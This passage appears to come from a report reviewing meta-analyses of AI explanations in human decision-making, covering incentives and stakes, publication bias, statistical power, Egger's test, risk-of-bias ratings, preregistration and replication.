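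One obstacle is that an organisation often finds out whether it was right for only some of its decisions. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital may never hear what happened to a patient it sent home. If explanations changed which applicants the bank accepted, simply comparing repayment rates with and without explanations would compare two different groups of people. Researchers could avoid this problem where every outcome is eventually known, such as in a factory that later tests every board. They could randomly switch explanations on or off for different workers and count the faults that got through.

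### Would higher stakes change the average effect?

No published synthesis seems to have tested stakes or payment as a moderator of the effect of explanations. Haag tested explanation type and risk of bias, and Schemmer and colleagues tested data type. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, an earlier version of their re-analysis, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) name incentive schemes among the design choices that shape a study's conclusions, but they examine feedback and explanations as moderators.

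Kaur and colleagues published a dataset of each study's incentive scheme and the apparent stakes of its task. An analyst could match it with the effect sizes from the meta-analyses, but this would still be a comparison across studies, so it could not show that payment caused a difference.

Researchers often assume that low stakes hide the benefits of explanations, because people skip them when they aren't paid for the effort of reading. If an explanation raises the scores of those who read it by 0.3 standard deviations, but only a third of participants read it, the experiment will show an average gain of 0.1. On this assumption, higher stakes should increase the effect.

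The cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues leads to a more complicated prediction. In the earlier example, a check using the explanation took 20 seconds and added 2 percentage points to accuracy. If people without an explanation could make the same check by working through the case themselves in 60 seconds, and their time is worth $12 an hour, the longer check would pay for itself only when a correct answer earns more than $10.

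| Value of a correct answer | Who checks | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | Nobody | None |
| $5 | Only people with the explanation | 2 points more accurate |
| $20 | Everybody | Equally accurate, 40 seconds faster |

Explanations improve accuracy most when the stakes are moderate. When the stakes are high, people check the answer with or without an explanation, so the benefit of an explanation is the time it saves. A field trial that measured only accuracy would miss this benefit. Because people differ in how they value their time, the effect on accuracy would rise and fall gradually as the stakes increase, rather than jump.

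Low stakes can also make explanations look better than they are. People may accept more advice when it comes with an explanation, even one they don't read, and this raises accuracy if the AI is usually right. With more at stake, they might examine the explanation, notice that it contains little useful information and go back to their own judgement.

Real stakes also tend to come with time pressure. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. Both a correct answer and 20 seconds of time are worth far more to a doctor than to a crowdworker. The low stakes in most experiments therefore make the average effect in practice more uncertain, but they don't show whether the effect measured in experiments is too high or too low.

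## Publication bias, statistical power and reproducibility

Low stakes make it harder to apply the experiments' results to practice. The pooled averages may also be inaccurate even for the experiments themselves, because a meta-analysis can include only the results that researchers published and described in enough detail.

### How results go missing

Publication bias arises when a study's findings affect its chance of being published. A team might test a new kind of highlighting, see no benefit and never write the paper. Selective reporting happens within a published paper. An experimenter who measured accuracy, speed, trust and mental effort can write mostly about whichever improved. A paper can also describe its findings honestly but leave out a number the meta-analyst needs, usually the standard deviation.

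Selective reporting is hard for readers to detect. Haag excluded 101 reports because they gave no measure of how well people performed. Most of the researchers behind these reports probably never measured performance, but readers can't tell whether any did and left out the results.

Schemmer and colleagues included only nine of 33 relevant articles in their meta-analysis, partly because of incomplete data. They don't report how many articles they excluded for that reason, but they say their comparison with AI-only groups was small mainly because articles gave no measure of spread for those groups. Haag excluded eight reports because researchers didn't answer his requests for standard deviations.

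These gaps may not be random. If a paper gives a t-statistic, an analyst can work back to the effect size without any standard deviation:

$$g\approx t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

With 50 people per group, an analyst can convert a reported t of 2.5 into an effect size (g) of about 0.50. But a researcher who finds nothing may write only that the difference was "not significant", from which the analyst can infer only that g lies between about −0.39 and 0.39. Nonsignificant results are therefore more likely to be left out of a meta-analysis, even when they have been published.

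Haag's eight lost reports could not have changed his average much. If all eight had an AI-only group and found no effect, and every report counted equally, adding them to the 23 reports behind his average would lower it from 0.09 to about 0.07. The eight would need an average effect of −0.26 to bring the overall average to zero.

Vaccaro and colleagues faced the same problem in their meta-analysis of synergy. When researchers didn't reply to requests for data, Vaccaro's team used software to read values from the published charts. Excluding every effect size estimated this way or from other indirect information changed the average shortfall only from −0.23 to −0.21.

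### How many people an experiment needs

Publication bias does the most damage when experiments are too small for the effects they study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs this many people in each group:

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 is the significance threshold, and adding 0.84 gives a study an 80% chance of reaching it if the effect is real. For Haag's average effect of 0.09, the formula gives about 1,940 people per group. With 50 people per group, the income experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 or more, roughly six times that average.

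Typical experiments fall between these sizes. Rong and colleagues found that experiments comparing separate groups of laypeople have around 350 participants on average. An experiment that splits 350 people into two groups is large enough to detect an effect of 0.30. If the true effect is 0.09, it has about a 13% chance of reaching significance.

Few researchers seem to work out beforehand how many participants they need. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022, and found that they rarely gave a reason for their sample size. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) summarises that review and reports that most of the papers generalised beyond the people tested.

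The required sample of 3,880 participants is large but possible for online studies, though not for studies that need radiologists. At the four dollars per person that Alufaisan and colleagues paid, an online sample of that size would cost about $15,500 before platform fees.

Pooling small experiments increases statistical power, but a meta-analysis can still miss a small effect. The published test statistic implies that Haag's average effect has a standard error of about 0.038. A similar collection of studies would reach significance about two times in three if the true average were 0.09, but only about one time in four if it were 0.05, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence against an effect that small.

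### Why small significant studies exaggerate

With 50 people per group, a g below about 0.39 can't be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.09, any significant gain is at least four times the true effect. The table shows the results for other group sizes, assuming the same true effect.

| People per group | Smallest significant gain | Chance of a significant gain | Average of the significant gains |
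|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 30% | 0.16 |
| 1,940 | 0.06 | 80% | 0.10 |

This can happen without anyone cheating. An experiment with 20 people per group reaches significance only when chance adds a lot to the true effect, so a reader who sees only the significant experiments will overestimate that effect. Some significant results even point in the wrong direction. With 50 people per group, about one in nine would show harm, although the true effect is a small benefit.

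The largest effect in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison with AI-only groups, a gain of 1.36 in the insulin task, comes from 15 people and a control group counted as eight. An analysis of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 or more. The interval, 0.40 to 2.32, excludes zero but is compatible with gains ranging from modest to implausibly large.

True effects do vary between settings, so explanations may really help more with insulin than elsewhere. A random-effects model can weigh this possibility by pulling each result towards the average, and it pulls harder when the result is imprecise:

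$$0.07+\frac{0.074}{0.074+0.24}\times(1.36-0.07)\approx 0.37$$

Here 0.074 is the variance of the true effects and 0.24 is the squared standard error of the insulin result. The best guess for the effect in the insulin dosing study is then about 0.4, which is well above average but less than a third of the published figure.

Even that may be too generous. Schemmer and colleagues write in their summary of the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that neither type of explanation significantly changed performance. That is hard to reconcile with an interval that starts at 0.40, especially since the original researchers could use the whole control group. A misread chart could explain the mismatch. Two members of Schemmer's team separately read missing measures of spread off plots and then discussed their differences. This guards against slips, but not against both readers misunderstanding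 what an error bar stands for.

### More decisions per person

Participants usually make many decisions, which makes each person's score more precise. It doesn't remove the differences in ability between people. If true ability has a variance of σ² and single answers have a variance of v around it, the variance of a score based on m decisions is

$$\sigma^2+\frac{v}{m}$$

Suppose that people's true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 7 points, which fits the spread in many of these experiments. The table gives the total number of people a study needs to have 80% power to detect a one-point gain in accuracy from explanations.

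| Decisions per person | Separate groups | Same people with and without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| 20 | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 2,800 | 1,300 |
| 200 | 1,900 | 320 |

With separate groups, a study would need about 1,500 people however many decisions each person made, because some people are better at the task than others. When the same people work with and without explanations, the number needed keeps falling as each person makes more decisions. The last column is optimistic because it assumes that explanations help everyone equally and that nothing learned in one half carries over to the other.

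Treating every decision as an independent observation makes an experiment look more powerful than it is. In the same example, 50 people per group who each make 50 decisions produce 2,500 answers per group. If explanations have no effect, an analyst who treats those answers as independent would find a significant difference about 18% of the time instead of 5%. The published test for the food photographs seems to make this mistake, so some of the significant results in the literature may be false positives even without selective reporting.

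### Funnel plots and Egger's test

If researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, small studies should show larger effects than big ones, as in the table of significant gains above. A funnel plot can show this pattern. It places each result's effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise results at the top. Without bias, the points spread out evenly towards the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one bottom corner is empty.

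Egger's test turns the picture into a regression of each result, divided by its standard error, on its precision:

$$\frac{g_i}{SE_i}=a+b\,\frac{1}{SE_i}\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad g_i=b+a\,SE_i$$

In the second form, b is the effect expected in an infinitely large study, and the intercept a measures how much effects grow as studies become less precise. If a is zero, the funnel is symmetrical.

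For explained AI against AI-only, Haag reports an intercept of 0.27 (−0.54 to 1.07, p = 0.52). He concludes that selective publication is unlikely to have biased the results. The interval doesn't support so firm a conclusion. A comparison with 50 people per group has a standard error of about 0.2, so the estimated intercept would inflate its effect by

$$0.27\times 0.2\approx 0.05$$

The estimated inflation is more than half of the average effect of 0.09. At the upper limit of the interval, the inflation would be 0.21, more than twice the average. At the lower limit, small studies would understate the effect by 0.11. The data are compatible both with no bias and with enough bias to explain the whole effect.

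For the comparison with unaided people, the intercept is 0.72 (−2.44 to 3.87). By the same calculation, the upper limit would mean an inflation of 0.77, more than the average gain of 0.52. Schemmer and colleagues report no test. A test on their 11 comparisons between AI with explanations and AI without them gives an intercept of about 1.0, with an interval from roughly −1.5 to 3.4, which is too wide to be useful.

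More data would narrow these intervals, but the test could still miss a bias that affects all the studies, because it compares small studies with large ones. Hardly any experiment in this literature has the 1,940 people per group needed to be a reliable benchmark.

Haag's 68 comparisons are also not independent, since they come from only 29 studies. Splitting a shared control group further distorts the plot by making experiments look smaller than they were. If an experimenter tests four explanations against one AI-only group, with 80 people in each group, every comparison is plotted as 80 people against 20, with a standard error of 0.25 instead of 0.16.

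Publication bias can also favour striking results in either direction. Researchers who propose a new explanation method want it to help, but a finding that explanations mislead people is interesting too. If journals favoured both kinds of result, the funnel plot would have a gap in the middle but still be symmetrical. The average effect might then be about right, but the effects would seem to vary more than they do. This bias can't be very strong here, since nine of the 11 comparisons in the first meta-analysis were published despite being non-significant.

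By a rough calculation, adding only about 30 unpublished comparisons with typical precision and an average effect of zero would make Haag's average non-significant. At his rate of 2.3 comparisons per study, that is about 13 studies.

#### Checks in the other meta-analyses

Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of funnel-plot asymmetry for synergy with either Egger's test (slope −0.67, −2.39 to 1.04) or a rank-based test. They add that publication bias would presumably favour successful combinations of people and AI, so any such bias would make the average shortfall look smaller than it is.

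The same tests do indicate bias in the gain over unaided people, with a slope of 1.96 (0.76 to 3.16, p = 0.002). If this is the usual slope per unit of standard error, a study with 50 people per group would overstate the gain by about 0.4, compared with an average gain of 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that selection happens in this comparison because many researchers and journals are mainly interested in whether AI helps people. They did not correct the estimate because the available methods can overcorrect.

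Funnel plots can be asymmetric without publication bias. The formula for the standard error of g includes g itself, so large effects automatically look less precise. When true effects vary as widely as they do here, this alone makes the plot asymmetric. Researchers may also run small studies where they expect large effects, which would have the same result. Still, the estimated average gain over unaided people is probably somewhat too high.

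Haag found no asymmetry in his version of this comparison, but his interval of −2.44 to 3.87 includes 1.96, so the two findings don't conflict. His test was too imprecise to detect a bias of that size.

In their meta-analysis of trust and explainability, Atf and Lewis judged the funnel plot by eye and reported no formal test. They described it as symmetrical and took the fact that most points fall inside the funnel as further evidence of minimal bias. The second argument doesn't work, because the share of points inside the funnel depends on how much the true effects vary. With the published I² of 78%, about 64% of the points should lie inside whether or not anyone suppressed results.

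Atf and Lewis's two averages are slightly better evidence. If small studies exaggerated the correlation, the random-effects average should be higher than the fixed-effect one, but it is lower (0.196 against 0.204). Unpublished null results may also bias correlations of this size less, because a survey of 200 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so fewer researchers get null results. Neither point accounts for the studies that Atf and Lewis excluded for not reporting the main statistics.

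### Weaker studies and larger effects

A published result can also mislead because the study itself was flawed. Haag rated the risk of bias in each of his 33 studies with RoB 2, a Cochrane tool. The reviewer answers set questions about five possible sources of bias, such as how participants were assigned to groups, and an algorithm turns the answers into a rating. He rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk.

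| Risk of bias | Explained AI against AI-only | Explained AI against unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.62 (0.34 to 0.91) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.81) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) | No studies |

In comparisons with AI-only groups, studies with a higher risk of bias find larger effects, and the average effects at the three risk levels differ significantly (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls from 0.09 to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15). Haag concludes that the true contribution of explanations is probably even smaller than his main estimate.

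The most common concerns were about random assignment. Many studies don't explain how they assigned participants or check whether the groups were similar at the start. Others removed participants after assignment, which can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that a fifth of the people in each group pay no attention and score 55%, while the rest score 72%. The experimenter then drops everyone who fails a check question about the explanation. Only the group that saw explanations gets this question, so its average rises from 68.6% to 72% while the other group's stays at 68.6%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a useless explanation would appear to have an effect of about g = 0.34. Haag doesn't say whether any high-risk study did this, but such a bias could easily produce an effect as large as theirs.

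However, the evidence for a steady trend is weak. The averages for "low risk" and "some concerns" differ by 0.06, which chance could easily produce. The p-value of 0.02 printed for the "some concerns" average is unreliable because it is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. The pattern therefore depends on four high-risk studies, which seem to supply nine of the 68 comparisons. Comparisons from the same study tend to agree, so the interval of 0.11 to 0.45 is too narrow.

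In Haag's earlier version with 14 papers, the average effect was 0.07 in low-risk studies, −0.02 in studies with some concerns and 0.38 in high-risk studies. Only the large effect in high-risk studies appears in both versions, which share much of their data.

In the comparison with unaided people, the order is reversed, although that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.31). Haag found no high-risk studies for this comparison, so it can't show whether such studies would exaggerate the effect here too. The high-risk studies he did find may also have used different tasks or explanations. Risk of bias explains little of the disagreement between studies, since I² is 53% without the high-risk studies and 50% with them.

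Selective reporting may also have affected the 0.05 for low-risk studies. Under RoB 2, a study raises concerns if the researchers published no analysis plan, because nobody can then check whether they reported selectively. Haag overrode the tool and rated a study low-risk when this was the only problem, since many fields and conferences don't expect a plan. Otherwise he would have had few low-risk studies to compare.

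### Preregistration

Researchers can make selective reporting visible by preregistering their studies. They record their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform with a time stamp before the study begins, then report any departures from the plan (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). The paper notes that some people expect preregistration to include reviewers assessing the plan, while others don't.

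Readers can use an unreviewed plan to check whether researchers switched outcomes, but the plan doesn't prevent publication bias, because the researchers can still leave a disappointing study unpublished. If a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before anyone knows the results, the findings can't influence that decision.

A plan is useful because an honest researcher has many reasonable ways to analyse the same data. She can look at all cases or only those where the AI was wrong, include or exclude people who answered very fast, and measure success by accuracy or by time. If she tries five independent analyses of a useless explanation, the chance that at least one is significant is

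$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%$$

Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still exceed 5%.

There is little evidence on whether preregistered studies of explanations find smaller effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded whether each of their 106 experiments was preregistered but published no comparison. The preregistered experiments described earlier had mixed results. Senoner and colleagues found large gains from heatmaps, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no improvement in decisions. These examples are too few to settle the question, but they show that preregistered studies don't always produce null results.

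### Open data

Vaccaro and colleagues put their data and code online, so anyone could now make the missing comparison. The forest plots from Schemmer and colleagues show the mean, standard deviation and size of every group, which is enough to repeat the whole analysis and spot doubtful rows. Haag offers his dataset on request. This helps, but he had to leave out eight reports himself because researchers didn't answer his requests for data.

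Vaccaro and colleagues propose a shared repository for the raw data, code, system outputs and participant logs from experiments on people working with AI. Analysts could use the raw data to calculate standard deviations missing from papers and to check whether a published test treated each person's answers as independent. The repository would not recover experiments that nobody submitted, unless researchers had to register a study before running it.

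### Replication

Replication is the most direct test of a published effect. The best-known results come from psychology. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) summarises a project, published in 2015, in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated earlier psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with only 36% of the replications, and effects in the replications were about half as large. Similar projects in economics also found smaller effects in replication.

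These figures don't transfer directly to studies of AI explanations. Most comparisons of explained AI with AI-only were not significant, so there is no well-known average effect to overturn. The psychology results are more useful as a warning about individual findings that stand out, such as a large gain in one task or an explanation type that works only for novices. It would also be wrong to halve Haag's estimate of 0.09, because it already includes many non-significant results, while the psychology replications started almost entirely from significant ones.

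No comparable project seems to exist for explainable AI or for human-computer interaction more widely. Most replications come from teams that repeated their own work, as in the studies with circuit boards, mushrooms and food photographs. Their main results on decisions and preferences held up.

The effect of feedback on error was less consistent, falling from 0.16 standard deviations in the first of Ahn and colleagues' two experiments to 0.05 in the second. This drop resembles the shrinkage found in psychology, but the samples of about 800 and 700 participants are too small to rule out chance. These examples probably make the field look more reproducible than it is, because a team whose second experiment failed to replicate the first might publish neither.

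The circuit-board experiment is a good candidate for an independent replication. Its effect is among the largest in the literature, and online participants seem to benefit almost as much as factory workers. A team that cautiously planned for the lower end of the original interval, a g of about 0.4, would need about 100 people per group. An independent test of the average effect would need nearly twenty times as many.
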